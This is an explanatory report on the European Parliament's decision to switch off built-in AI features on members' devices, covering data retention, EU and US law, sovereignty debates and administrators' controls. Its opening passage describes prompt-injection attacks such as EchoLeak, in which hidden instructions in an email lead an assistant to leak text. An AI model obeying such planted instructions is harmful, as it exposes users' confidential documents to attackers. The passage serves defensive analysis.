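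Neither Cato nor Microsoft knows of a customer who lost data through ReLeak. This is only partly reassuring, because EchoLeak could hide its instructions from the user, and a victim might not have noticed anything to report. Outsiders also depend largely on Microsoft to detect such attacks.

Moving the model onto the tablet would not remove the problem, because a local model can also follow an attacker's instructions in an email. If the assistant can only display a summary and has no network access, an attacker might distort the summary but could not use the assistant to steal the text. If it can also send messages, open web addresses or save files to a shared folder, the attacker may be able to steal the text even though the model runs locally. A simple summary button is therefore safer than an "enhanced virtual assistant" of the kind the Parliament reportedly switched off, if that assistant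 could act on a user's behalf.

### What the provider keeps

The Parliament's officials reportedly worried about training because, as Computing explains, confidential text could surface outside its original context. Training adjusts a model's parameters to make it better at predicting the training text, and models sometimes learn passages well enough to repeat them, mostly passages that appear many times. An amendment that appears in only one email is unlikely to reappear word for word in a stranger's chat, though nobody can rule it out.

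Storage is probably the more practical problem. A company has to collect text before training on it, and employees, intruders or a court may get access to the copy while it exists. A promise not to train on customers' data therefore covers only part of the risk, because a provider could keep that promise and still store every document for years.

The terms depend on the product and the account. CPO Magazine reports that Microsoft does not train on business customers' Microsoft 365 Copilot interactions. The OpenAI models that Copilot uses through Microsoft's cloud do not cache users' content, and nobody reviews it for abuse. But Microsoft stores the prompts and answers in encrypted form, including references to the documents used for each answer, and the customer's administrators can search and manage them. So a summary of a confidential email might remain in the Copilot history after an MEP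 deleted the email.

That description dates from early 2026, before Microsoft began in July to let OpenAI's own servers handle some requests. An IT department would have to check whether the same terms apply on those servers.

Terms for consumer accounts can be looser. Under OpenAI's 2024 terms for ChatGPT on Apple devices, signed-in users' account settings determined whether their data could be used for training. Samsung's notice to administrators shows that terms for organisations are not always strict either. Apple, by contrast, promises that Private Cloud Compute does not keep the text at all. The officials' worry was reasonable for some products, but it would be wrong to say that AI providers in general train on what users upload.

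The same person may use several AI services in a day. Computing mentions studies in which employees often pasted internal documents into AI tools, sometimes breaking company rules without realising it. If an MEP summarises a draft through an official account and then pastes the same draft into a personal chatbot, the personal account's terms apply to that second copy, regardless of the terms the Parliament has negotiated for the official account.

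On-device processing prevents this kind of failure as long as the text really stays on the device, because the provider never receives it and can't store it or train on it.

### A break-in at the provider

An intruder can take only what the provider holds, so the damage depends heavily on how long the provider keeps it. Suppose an MEP asks an assistant to process ten documents every working day. If the provider deletes each request after 30 days, it holds about 210 of her documents at any time, assuming 21 working days in that period. If it deletes nothing, with 220 working days a year, it will hold this many by the end of her five-year term:

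10 × 220 × 5 = 11,000 documents

Deleting text immediately would leave almost nothing in storage to steal, but an intruder who stayed in the system might read new requests as they arrived. Encrypting stored text helps if someone copies the disks, but it helps less if the intruder also gets the keys or an administrator's account.

The Parliament has already had a breach of this general kind, though it did not involve AI. On 26 April 2024 it informed the EDPS, the data-protection authority for EU institutions, of a breach in its recruitment application, PEOPLE. Euronews (2024) describes PEOPLE as an external application controlled by the Parliament's human resources department, and says the breach affected around 8,000 candidates for temporary jobs, including parliamentary assistants. The Austrian privacy group noyb counts more than 8,000 people but calls them current and former employees.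 Many were probably both, since successful candidates went on to work there.

The Parliament told these people that the breach had compromised every document they had uploaded. On 31 May it advised them to replace their passports and identity cards and offered to pay for the replacements. When noyb filed two complaints with the EDPS in August, it was still unclear how the breach had happened or how long the attackers had access.

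One complaint also concerned the Parliament's refusal to delete a complainant's data on request. A provider that keeps old prompts creates the same risk, because retained data can leak later. noyb's page on the first complaint, *C086-01 European Parliament*, still listed it as pending 13 months after filing.

Processing an MEP's documents on her own device would keep them out of a breach at an AI provider. It would not protect documents that she or the Parliament stores elsewhere, and it would make the device's security more important.

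### Why the Parliament is a target

Attackers have already targeted those devices. On 20 February 2024, a routine check found traces of spyware on two phones connected to the Parliament's Subcommittee on Security and Defence, according to InCyber's *Spyware traces in smartphones of MEPs*. The next day, the Parliament asked the subcommittee's members and staff to hand in their phones for analysis. A spokesperson told The Record that the Parliament watched these phones closely because of the subcommittee's sensitive work (*European Parliament defense subcommittee phones show ‘traces’ of hacking*).

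Reports disagree about whose phones they were. The Record, citing Politico, says that one belonged to a member and the other to a staffer, while InCyber says both belonged to members. Agence Europe's *Spying on elected representatives and journalists* also cites Politico, but names two MEPs, including the subcommittee's chair, Nathalie Loiseau, and identifies the spyware as Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. The safest reading is that the check found signs of an attack on two people close to EU defence policy. The traces alone don't show what, if anything, the attackers took.

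Spyware aimed at a defence politician's phone is better evidence of deliberate targeting than the PEOPLE breach, where the attackers and their motive are unknown. Someone willing to use spyware might also hide instructions for an AI assistant in an email, which costs far less.

Spyware also limits what the Parliament could gain from on-device processing. Spyware that controls a phone can often read the screen and the data apps store, without intercepting anything sent to a server. If a local assistant has condensed months of correspondence into summaries and a search index, an intruder may find the important passages faster than in the original mailbox.

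## Which European and American laws apply to the data?

A government can obtain a document by ordering the company that holds it to hand it over. EU law mostly applies earlier, setting the conditions under which the Parliament may give the document to a company. American law determines what the company must do if US authorities ask for it. No quoted passage of the IT service's email mentions a law, but these rules apply regardless.

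### The rules for EU institutions

The EU's own institutions handle personal data under Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, not the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers companies and national authorities. The two laws are closely similar, but the institutions answer to the EDPS instead of a national regulator. Under both laws, whoever decides why and how to use personal data is the controller, and a company that handles the data on the controller's behalf is a processor. The Parliament is normally the controller for the services it provides on official devices, but an MEP who keeps a list of supporters for her own political work may herself be a controller under the GDPR.

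Four of the Regulation's duties matter most for AI features:

- The Parliament may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, under a contract that limits them to its documented instructions. A processor needs written authorisation to bring in a subprocessor.
- The Parliament must protect the data with security measures that fit the risk.
- Before it starts any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, it must write an impact assessment. This describes the processing and weighs its necessity against its dangers. If the Parliament cannot reduce a high risk by reasonable means, it must consult the EDPS.
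- It may let personal data leave the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) only on specified grounds. Usually, either the European Commission has formally found that the destination protects data well enough (an adequacy decision) or a contract supplies equivalent safeguards.

The Parliament must also be able to show that it complies with the rules, so if nobody knows whether a feature meets them, that counts against the Parliament.

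The fines are small, at most €50,000 per infringement and €500,000 a year, and the EDPS can impose them only after an institution disobeys an order. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4 percent of a large company's worldwide turnover. An order to stop the data flows is more powerful than a fine, because it could leave an institution without software it uses all day.

Regulation 2018/1725 protects only personal data, and some of the Parliament's most sensitive papers contain very little. A list of the concessions a political group would accept on a trade file, for example, might name nobody. Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2023/2841 covers the security of the institutions' networks and systems, whether or not they hold personal data. It required each institution to set up a framework for managing cyber risk by April 2025, assess its cybersecurity maturity by July, adopt security measures by September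 and approve a cybersecurity plan by 8 January 2026. The measures must address cloud services and supplier security. The final deadline fell less than six weeks before the switch-off. The timing may be a coincidence, but an IT department that had just reviewed its suppliers would have had good reason to examine features added through software updates.

The EDPS also issued guidance on generative AI for the institutions in June 2024 and revised it in October 2025, adding a compliance checklist and more help with identifying the controller and the processor. The guidance creates no new duties, but the EDPS enforces the Regulation, so an institution that ignores the checklist will probably have to explain why.

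The EU's AI Act is less relevant here than its name suggests. It mainly regulates AI systems according to the harm they could do, for example in hiring or policing, and has few rules about where an ordinary summary tool sends the contents of an email.

### A feature with unknown data flows

Suppose a constituent writes to an MEP about his asylum case, and she wants to summarise the letter with a tool built into her official tablet. Before the Parliament allowed this, it would have to work through roughly these steps:

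1. Identify the data. The letter contains the man's name and nationality, and perhaps his health or political opinions. The Regulation gives health and political opinions extra protection, so the Parliament needs a stronger justification for processing them.
2. Establish the maker's role. If the maker only produces the summary, it is a processor and needs a contract with the Parliament. If it also uses the letter to improve its models, it is acting for its own purposes, and the Parliament needs a legal ground for giving it the letter.
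3. Find out who else receives the text. The Parliament cannot authorise a subprocessor that it does not know about.
4. Assess the risk. This depends on how much text the tool sends, how long each company keeps it and who can read it.
5. Trace the countries involved. The Parliament needs a valid ground for each transfer outside the European Economic Area, including remote access by a company's engineers elsewhere.

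Since the IT service did not yet know how much data the features shared, it could not have finished step 4 for at least some of them, and steps 3 and 5 would have been doubtful too. Step 2 may have been a separate problem, because the terms a user accepts when setting up a tablet are unlikely to limit the maker to using the data as the Parliament instructs.

A tool that works entirely on the tablet avoids most of these problems. The Parliament still has to secure the device and justify the processing, but no outside processor receives the text and no data goes abroad. The Regulation therefore gives the Parliament a reason to keep a feature off until it knows what data the feature sends and where, but doesn't require it to treat every feature the same way.

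The same rules applied before 16 February, so the Parliament might already have infringed the Regulation if a feature had been sending constituents' letters to a company without a suitable contract. It is debatable whether the Parliament would also have had to report a data breach, because the Regulation defines a breach as a failure of security, and a feature that sends text to its maker may be working as the maker intended.

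### The Commission's Microsoft 365 case

The best precedent is the EDPS's investigation into the use of Microsoft 365 by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The EDPS opened it in May 2021, after the Schrems II judgment of July 2020. In that case, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an agreement on data transfers to the United States because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection.

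The decision of 8 March 2024 focused on purpose limitation, international transfers and unauthorised disclosures (EDPS, 2024). Purpose limitation means that an organisation may collect data only for specific, stated purposes. The Commission's contract had not specified clearly enough which types of personal data Microsoft could collect or for what purposes. The Commission had also not ensured that data leaving the European Economic Area would have equivalent protection.

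The EDPS found that the Commission, which had drafted the Regulation and is one of the best-staffed institutions in Brussels, could not say precisely what its main software supplier did with its data. Two years later, the Parliament's IT service described a similar gap in its knowledge. The Commission kept using the software while it looked for answers, whereas the Parliament switched off the built-in AI features.

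The EDPS ordered the Commission to bring its use of Microsoft 365 into compliance by 9 December 2024. By the same date, the Commission had to suspend data flows to Microsoft, its affiliates and its subprocessors in countries without an adequacy decision. The Commission and Microsoft challenged the decision in court, according to Digital Watch's *EU reviews Microsoft 365 data compliance*.

The Commission submitted a compliance report in December 2024 and, after several discussions, sent a letter about additional measures on 3 July 2025, according to the EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance with data protection* (2025). The Commission specified the types of data and the purposes for which they could be processed. MLex's *Microsoft 365 data protection breaches remedied, EU privacy watchdog closes probe* (2025) adds that the Commission and Microsoft revised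 the technology as well as the contract, with new limits on international transfers. New contract terms also restricted when Microsoft could disclose data to authorities or keep a request for it secret.

The head of the EDPS closed the case in a letter of 11 July 2025, more than four years after the investigation began. Hessel (2025), in *Proceedings closed*, considers Microsoft's EU Data Boundary the decisive factor.

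The Parliament can probably benefit from some of this. The letter *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission’s use of Microsoft 365* (Wiewiórowski, 2025) refers to amended data-protection terms in the Inter-Institutional Licensing Agreement, a framework through which EU institutions buy Microsoft's products. An institution that buys under the agreement could start from better terms than the Commission had in 2021. It would still have to choose its own settings and make its own assessment, and the agreement would not help with a tablet from Apple or Samsung.

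The closure also provides little evidence about whether AI features comply with data protection law. The EDPS found that the Commission complied in its use of Microsoft 365 "as examined by the EDPS", and it began examining the package almost two years before Microsoft announced Copilot. Anthropic's models in Copilot run outside the EU Data Boundary, so if Hessel is right that the boundary was the deciding factor in the case, an institution could not use the closure to justify turning those models on.

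### How American authorities could get the data

US authorities have several ways to demand data from a company, and they differ in purpose and in how much a judge checks.

| | Criminal warrant | Administrative subpoena | Section 702 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Investigating a crime | An agency's own inquiry | Foreign intelligence |
| What it can reach | Emails, documents and records | Mainly account details and records | Communications and records |
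| Judge's role | Approves each warrant | None, unless someone objects | Approves yearly rules, not each target |
| Does the server's location matter? | No | No | Less settled |

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider served with an American warrant to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the server is. Storing the MEP's summary in Frankfurt would therefore not protect it from a warrant if an American company controlled the server. The act settled a dispute that began in 2013, when American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft argued that an American warrant did not extend to Ireland, and the case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress changed the law.

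Under the Act, American police can read the content of European emails only with a warrant from a judge, and they must show probable cause that the emails contain evidence of a crime. The US Justice Department also advises prosecutors to approach an organisation directly, where practical, before going to its cloud provider. Most of the Parliament's papers would be of no use in an American criminal case, but correspondence with a lobbyist whom the US suspects of evading sanctions might be useful. A court can forbid the provider to tell its customer about a warrant.

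The Act can also apply to European companies, because its reach depends on whether an American court has jurisdiction over the provider. A European company with substantial business in the United States could fall under that jurisdiction. Choosing a company with its headquarters in Paris therefore reduces the risk but may not eliminate it.

Administrative subpoenas have fewer checks because an agency can issue them without a judge's approval. Computing reports that in the weeks before the switch-off, the US Department of Homeland Security sent technology companies hundreds of subpoenas about people who had criticised the Trump administration. Meta, Google and Reddit reportedly complied in several cases. Such a subpoena would not normally yield the text of an MEP's email, but it could identify an account's owner, which might be enough to expose a source who had written to the MEP anonymously.

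Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is more worrying for a parliament. It lets US agencies compel communications companies to help them monitor foreigners outside the United States. A special court reviews the programme's rules each year, but no judge approves individual targets, who need not be suspected of any wrongdoing. Foreign intelligence can include information about US foreign affairs, and an MEP who negotiates on trade or the war in Ukraine has a lot of such information. A 2022 presidential order requires surveillance to be proportionate and forbids agencies to steal trade secrets to benefit American companies, but it still allows a wide range of political intelligence gathering.

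Between 2020 and early 2022, FBI staff made more than 278,000 improper searches of databases that hold communications collected under Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Some of these searches were about members of the US Congress. MEPs have fewer protections than members of Congress, because most of the safeguards concern Americans.

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act was in force on the day of the switch-off. Congress had renewed it in April 2024 for two years, to 20 April 2026. Even if Congress let it expire, surveillance under an existing yearly approval could continue until that approval ran out.

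In 2013, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported, from documents that Edward Snowden had leaked, that the US National Security Agency had spied on EU offices. This shows that American intelligence was interested in the EU's internal discussions, though not that the agency used section 702 or would look for an MEP's AI summaries. AI providers now hold some of the material the agency would have wanted.

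### The EU-US Data Privacy Framework

Despite these powers, the EU currently allows personal data to be sent to American companies that certify that they follow a set of privacy principles. It does so under the Data Privacy Framework, an adequacy decision that the Commission adopted in July 2023. EU institutions can rely on the decision under Regulation 2018/1725, just as businesses can under the GDPR.

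The Court of Justice had already struck down two predecessors, Safe Harbour in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020. To avoid a third such ruling, the US government limited surveillance in the presidential order of 2022 and created the Data Protection Review Court, which hears complaints from Europeans. Despite its name, the court is part of the US Justice Department. It would tell an MEP who complained only that it had either found no violation or ordered a remedy, so she would not learn whether anyone had watched her.

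Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework, arguing that the review court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without a judge's prior approval. The General Court rejected his case on 3 September 2025. It found that the rules on appointing and dismissing the review court's judges protected their independence well enough. It also held that EU law does not require prior approval for bulk collection as long as a court can review it afterwards.

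The General Court assessed the framework as it stood in July 2023, so its judgment does not account for later changes. In January 2025, President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which helps to supervise American surveillance, and left it without enough members to make decisions. The General Court said that the Commission must keep monitoring American law and can suspend or amend the framework if protection declines.

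Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice at the end of October 2025. An appeal does not suspend the framework, so companies could keep using it, but the same court had struck down both of its predecessors. After a hearing in July 2026, White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* still referred to "lingering questions" about the framework's stability.

If the framework were struck down, the Microsoft 365 precedent would be affected too. The EDPS's suspension order applied only to countries without an adequacy decision, so it did not stop transfers to certified companies in the United States. Without the framework, the US would have no adequacy decision, and institutions would have to rely on contracts and show that American surveillance law did not undermine them. That would be difficult, because the same law was the reason the earlier agreements were struck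 down.

Even a secure framework would only partly help the Parliament. It would make the transfer of personal data lawful and give people a way to complain, but it would not prevent a US agency from reading a document or protect a confidential negotiating position that contains no personal data.

### Can encryption, European servers or contracts keep the data out of reach?

On 10 June 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry. PPC Land's *Microsoft gets EU hall pass despite admitting it can't protect European data* (2025) recounts that a senator asked him whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's explicit authorisation. He said he could not, but that it had never happened.

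Carniaux's answer is compatible with the EDPS's decision to close the Microsoft 365 case a month later, although PPC Land sees a "striking disconnect" between them. The EDPS had to decide whether the Commission had met the Regulation's conditions, which require sufficient safeguards but don't require that foreign access be impossible. Carniaux was asked for an absolute guarantee, which no company subject to American law could honestly give. The headline's claim that Microsoft "can't protect" European data also goes well beyond what he said. The Parliament could reasonably accept the remaining risk for a meeting agenda but not for a negotiating position on trade with the United States.

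Encryption protects stored files very well if only the customer holds the key, because the company can then hand over only unreadable text. The CLOUD Act does not require the company to be able to decrypt it. But a cloud model needs the document in readable form. Private cloud designs that delete each request immediately would leave little to obtain with a warrant afterwards, though their operators could in principle change the system to capture future requests.

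Storing data on European servers reduces transfers abroad, which helps an institution comply with Regulation 2018/1725, and puts the hardware under European law. But an American company can still control data stored there, and the CLOUD Act's test is control. Moving the data to a provider with no American parent and no business in the United States would do more to protect it from the Act. A European company can also run American software on its own servers. In France, Capgemini and Orange created the company Bleu to offer Microsoft's cloud services this way, so that Microsoft would not operate the system or hold the customers' data.

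Contracts can oblige a provider to challenge a demand in court, hand over as little data as possible and warn the customer. These promises have some value, because companies do contest demands, as Microsoft did over the Dublin emails, but a contract cannot cancel a valid American order. EU law generally doesn't recognise a foreign court's demand for data unless an international agreement supports it, so a company that received an American order without such an agreement might have to break either American or European law. A protocol to the EU treaties makes the Union's archives inviolable, but it does not bind the United States.

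The three measures protect data better together than separately, and they can protect stored documents very well. For an AI feature, the most reliable protection is to run the model on a computer that belongs to the Parliament or to a company that US authorities cannot compel. Where the model was developed matters less, because if the Parliament downloads an American model and runs it on its own servers, the developer never receives the documents and cannot hand them over.

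Governments may also be able to access data held by European-owned companies. A company in Germany or Hungary has to obey its own country's surveillance laws, and national governments often have a strong interest in what the Parliament is planning. But the EU's courts can review many of those laws, and an MEP can challenge them in a European court, while she has far less influence over American laws.

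### The argument for digital sovereignty

Well before the switch-off, MEPs were calling for digital sovereignty, the aim of not depending on foreign companies and foreign law for essential digital services. The European Parliament's *Report on European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure* (2025) came out of its industry committee in June 2025. A Parliament summary describes members' concern about excessive dependence on non-European companies in cloud infrastructure, semiconductors, AI and cybersecurity. In November 2025, a cross-party group of MEPs urged the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, to replace the institution's Microsoft software with European alternatives.

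The argument combines the fear that a foreign government might read European documents with the fear that it might cut off a service Europe depends on. MEPs got a concrete example of the second in June 2026, when the US government required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its Claude Mythos and Fable models. White reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after Anthropic worked to address the government's concerns. But Europeans had learned that the US government could withdraw access to a leading AI model and that no European authority could prevent it.

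The Parliament's internal market committee questioned Anthropic about this on 14 July. It had asked for the company's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, but Anthropic sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. Dirk Gotink, a Dutch MEP, said the American decision suggested the transatlantic partnership was less solid than Europeans had expected. Greenberg said Anthropic would cooperate with the US government on a framework that gave customers and governments more predictability. This did little to reassure MEPs, because the company could not promise what the US government would do. Kim van Sparrentak, another Dutch MEP, told Politico afterwards that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe".

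MEPs broadly agree on the problem but differ on what to do about it. In a plenary debate on 19 May, covered in Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* (2026), Leïla Chaibi of The Left called for investment in the French company Mistral AI before it was "too late". Markéta Gregorová of the Greens deplored Europe's dependence, but also wanted Europe to get access to Anthropic's Mythos "at any cost and as quickly as possible". These two views can be consistent, because Europe may need the strongest available model now to find weaknesses in its computer systems, and a European equivalent could take years.

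Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, replied that existing EU law provided the tools to deal with the risks, but that Europe also had to strengthen its own capabilities. Nine days later, *EU should build chips, cloud and AI capacity to curb reliance* (Tar and Newman, 2026) described draft Commission documents that called for stronger European alternatives in chips, cloud services, AI models and open-source software.

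### The resolution of 12 November 2026

On 12 November, the Parliament adopted a resolution on the institutional aspects of AI by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) reports that the resolution calls for giving priority to European AI tools, particularly within EU institutions. The resolution also calls for human oversight of AI in the institutions and states that AI must not replace human political responsibility.

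The preference for European tools seems to be a late addition. The rapporteur, the MEP responsible for drafting the text, was Emmanouil Kefalogiannis, according to the European Parliament's *The Institutional aspects of AI* (2026). His draft of 25 March, whose Greek version is the European Parliament's *σχετικά με τις θεσμικές πτυχές της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), contains no such clause. It mentions the EU's sovereignty once, in a paragraph about the Parliament's oversight of international AI policy. MEPs therefore added the preference between March and November, a period that included the May debate and the American restrictions on Anthropic's models. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that those events influenced them.

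The March draft focused more on the Parliament's knowledge of AI. It proposed a "European Parliament AI observatory", a permanent unit that would advise committees and could help monitor the effects of AI systems within the institution. The November resolution kept the proposal. Such a unit might have helped with the question the IT service faced in February, although the draft describes the unit's work as analysis and gives it no power to approve or block software.

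The resolution is not binding, as Haberler's *Avrupa Parlamentosu yapay zekada insan denetimi çağrısını 405 oyla kabul etti* (2026) notes, so it does not oblige the IT service to remove American products. The Brussels Times does not say what would make a tool European. The term could refer to the company that developed the model, the company that runs it or the location of the servers, and each would protect different things. A French model on an American company's cloud would support a European developer but leave the documents within reach of an American warrant. An American model on the Parliament's own servers would keep the documents out of reach of such a warrant but would not support a European developer.

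By then, the Parliament was relying on both American and European suppliers. Collins (2026), in *‘Parliament has not been immune to AI slop’*, says that EPGenAI Hub has models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as well as Mistral.

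## Was switching everything off the right measure?

The switch-off was a reasonable first step because the IT service did not know where members' papers were going and could turn the features back on at any time. But the case for the measure weakens the longer it lasts. The switch-off also did not prevent MEPs from pasting confidential emails into a public chatbot, which may be the bigger risk.

### The case for stopping first

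It makes sense to leave the features off until someone finds out whether the service provider keeps copies of the data it receives. If it deletes every request immediately, the Parliament has lost only some convenience, and the IT service can turn a summary button back on in an afternoon. If it keeps copies, each further day of use would have added to them, and the IT service can't retrieve an email that the provider has already received.

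Some security specialists give similar advice about one such feature, email summaries. Tenable's *2.5.1.3 Ensure Mail Summarization Is Disabled* recommends turning them off on Macs. The check is based on a benchmark from the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that publishes recommended settings. It describes the safeguards as strong, but recommends that organisations with highly sensitive mail process it only through services they have approved.

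This reasoning works best for a short stop, because the cost keeps growing. Suppose the features would save each of the 720 MEPs five minutes per working day, a figure invented for illustration:

720 × 5 = 3,600 minutes, or 60 hours a day

The Parliament would lose 1,200 hours of work over 20 working days and 12,000 over 200, roughly what seven people work in a year. Testing the main features on a few tablet models should take far less time. Not knowing where the data goes is a good reason to switch the features off in February, but it is a much weaker reason to keep them off by December, because the Parliament would have had time to test them.

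The IT service may also never meet its own condition for turning the features back on. The email, which Privacy Guides' *EU Parliament blocks AI tools over cyber, privacy fears* reproduces in part, keeps them off "until this is fully clarified". If every update can change what a feature sends, nobody can ever fully clarify it. Approving a feature for one software version and checking it again at the next would be more workable. No outlet has reported the Parliament turning any of the features back on.

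### The case for managing the features instead

Kilcoyne makes the most detailed criticism in *The European Parliament Should Manage Built-In AI, Not Disable It*. He wants the Parliament to reverse the measure immediately and warns that it could become permanent, as the 2023 TikTok ban has. He writes for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives funding from large technology companies.

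He argues that the Parliament should judge a cloud service by its contract, security certificates and audits, not by whether it includes AI. That is a sensible long-term rule, but a weaker objection to a temporary stop in February. The Parliament could have learned only part of what it needed from certificates, because an auditor can confirm that a provider protects its servers well without finding out what a tablet sends to them.

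Kilcoyne is more persuasive about whom the switch-off affects most. The Parliament works in 24 official languages, which makes 552 combinations of source and target language. He expects small delegations to miss AI writing and translation tools most because they have fewer staff to do the work by hand. He gives no figures, but his claim is plausible. The Parliament has professional translators for its official documents, so the loss would mostly affect quick, informal work, such as getting the gist of a colleague's email in Finnish.

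He also fears that a rule against features that scan text would take away proofreading, predictive text and accessibility tools. Whether it would depends on the system. On iPhones and iPads, Apple gives administrators separate switches for spell check, autocorrection and the predictive keyboard, which are all years older than its AI features. An IT department can therefore block AI rewriting and leave spell check on.

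In *The shift to containment in modern AI cybersecurity*, Trevor Dearing criticises organisations that either ban AI completely or have no rules at all. But he calls the Parliament's approach "mature and pragmatic" because it temporarily shut down the risky features and left low-risk features and core services running. That may give the IT service too much credit, since no quoted passage of the email describes sorting features by risk.

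For the longer term, Dearing recommends limiting each AI tool to approved systems and the data it needs. He works for Illumio, which sells software that does this, but the idea has merit. If an assistant can connect only to the Parliament's own mail server, an attacker who plants a hidden instruction has few ways to get data out. This takes more preparation than switching the features off, because administrators must first know which connections the assistant needs.

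### What an administrator can turn off

An organisation controls its tablets by enrolling them with a device management service, which sends settings that each tablet applies and the user can't change. The Parliament has not named its systems, so what its administrators could do is uncertain, but the controls offered by device makers show how practical the critics' alternative is.

Apple's controls work mostly feature by feature. Administrators have separate switches for features including Writing Tools (which rewrites and proofreads text), web page summaries in Safari, suggested replies in Mail and transcription in Notes. They can also block ChatGPT and other outside services, require people to use them without signing in, or allow only one workspace belonging to the organisation.

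Apple Intelligence has no single off switch, according to Ladchartabi's *Apple Intelligence MDM Restrictions*, a guide from the device-management company trio.so. A few features, including natural-language search in Photos and Siri's use of personal context, have no switch at all. If the Parliament's tablets were iPads, "switching everything off" would have meant turning off features one at a time, and those few could not have been turned off.

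Apple does not offer administrators the compromise of blocking cloud processing while keeping on-device features. An Apple product manager confirmed this on the company's developer forum, in reply to a question posted after the switch-off, when version 27 of Apple's operating systems was in testing. Administrators could instead turn off the individual features that may use Apple's servers. The exceptions are dictation and translation, which administrators can require to stay on the device.

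Most of the switches also require the iPhone or iPad to be in "supervised" mode, which is for devices that an organisation owns. When Microsoft added Apple Intelligence settings to Intune, its device-management service, it said personal iPhones and iPads had no such device controls. This helps explain why the IT service could only give advice about private phones. On an unsupervised device, Ladchartabi writes, the restriction fails without an error message, so an administrator might believe a feature was off while an MEP was using it.

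Google and Microsoft offer some broader controls. In Chrome, one policy sets the default for many generative AI features, and an administrator can allow those features without letting Google use the data to improve its models. A privacy setting in Microsoft's office programs turns off functions that send a document's content to the cloud for analysis. These include Copilot but also some proofreading and translation tools, so Kilcoyne's fear is better founded in those programs than on an iPad.

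### What updates change

Administrators need to keep checking their settings after switching features off, because updates can change both the features and the controls. Ladchartabi reports that Apple began turning Apple Intelligence on by default with iOS 18.3 and macOS 15.3. An IT department that had relied on users not to opt in would have lost that protection with an ordinary update.

New features can also arrive before the switches that block them. Apple brought suggested replies in Mail to Macs with macOS 15.1 in October 2024, but the switch that blocks them needs macOS 15.4, released five months later. In version 26.4, Apple began replacing the old switches with a new kind of setting, so administrators have to check which kind their management service sends to each device.

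Microsoft has been more cautious with Recall, a Windows feature that keeps searchable snapshots of the screen. It stays off on PCs that an organisation manages unless an administrator allows it. If every new AI feature worked this way, an IT department could approve each one when it was ready, and the argument for a general switch-off would be much weaker.

Apple lets administrators delay updates on supervised devices, which gives them time to examine what is new. But an update that adds an AI feature may also fix a security flaw, and the Parliament has already found traces of spyware on phones. Waiting two months to inspect a summary tool could leave devices exposed to a greater danger than the tool itself.

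### One confidential email, four settings

Take again the MEP who wants her official tablet to summarise a colleague's confidential email. The IT service could set the tablet up in four ways:

| Setting | Who else could receive the text | Cost to the MEP | What the administrator must verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features on | The device maker, perhaps a third company | None | Each feature's destination, storage and terms, again after every update |
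| All features off | Nobody, through built-in features | She reads the email herself | That every feature has a working switch, including new ones |
| On-device only | Nobody, if the text stays on the tablet | Weaker summaries, with some features or languages missing | That no feature falls back on a server |
| One approved service only | The provider the Parliament chose | Extra steps, and waiting until the service is ready | The contract, storage, subprocessors and access rights |

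With all features on, she gets the best summary for the least effort, but the administrator has the most to check. With everything off, her effort depends on what she has to read. One email might take her a minute, but a thread of 60 messages in a language she reads slowly could take an hour, and that is when she would be most tempted to open a chatbot.

On-device processing looks like the best compromise for a short email because it keeps the text from the provider and still saves her some time. It would not remove the risk of prompt injection. MEPs who work in less common languages might also lose the summary, which could hurt the same small delegations that Kilcoyne worries about.

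Enforcing it is harder. Apple's switch for email summaries blocks those that a user requests but not automatic ones. In the version that Dittmar and colleagues tested, requested summaries went to Apple's servers and automatic previews were generated on the Mac, so turning off the switch would have done almost exactly what the critics want.

An administrator could not safely rely on this, because Apple can move either function in a later version. Tenable also contradicts Apple's guidance, saying that the same switch removes the automatic summaries. Apple is the better authority on its own switch, but an administrator would have to test it to be sure.

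Testing may not establish whether a feature keeps data on the device either. An administrator posting on the community forum of Jamf, which makes device-management software, described checking a Mac's logs to see which Apple Intelligence features could use the cloud. Almost all of them mixed local and cloud processing. Suggested replies had stayed local in the administrator's earlier tests, but the log showed that they could go to Apple's servers under some conditions. Even if many test emails stayed on the Mac, a much longer one might not.

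The administrator could instead block the maker's AI servers on the Parliament's network. The block would not work when the MEP used mobile data or hotel Wi-Fi, unless the tablet sent all its traffic through the Parliament's network first. Apple also puts the switch for its report of requests sent to the cloud in the same list as the switches for the AI features. An administrator who turned off the whole list would lose the log that could show whether the tablet was still sending requests.

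An approved service is better for long documents because it can use a large model under terms the Parliament has negotiated. The provider still receives the text unless the Parliament runs the model itself. The service must also respect the MEP's access rights and be convenient enough that she will use it.

Making an approved service the only one available would also require the Parliament to turn off the competing built-in features. The Parliament was still testing its own service, the EPGenAI Hub, in July, so members went at least five months without the built-in tools or that replacement. In February, the Parliament had no approved service ready and no reliable way to confirm that the built-in features processed data only on the device, so turning them all off was the safest setting the IT service could apply quickly.

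### Do people move to other tools?

Kilcoyne argues that the restriction pushes AI use onto personal devices and outside apps, where the Parliament cannot see it. Dearing likewise says that people will always find workarounds if an organisation disables AI completely. If they are right, the switch-off could increase the exposure it was meant to reduce.

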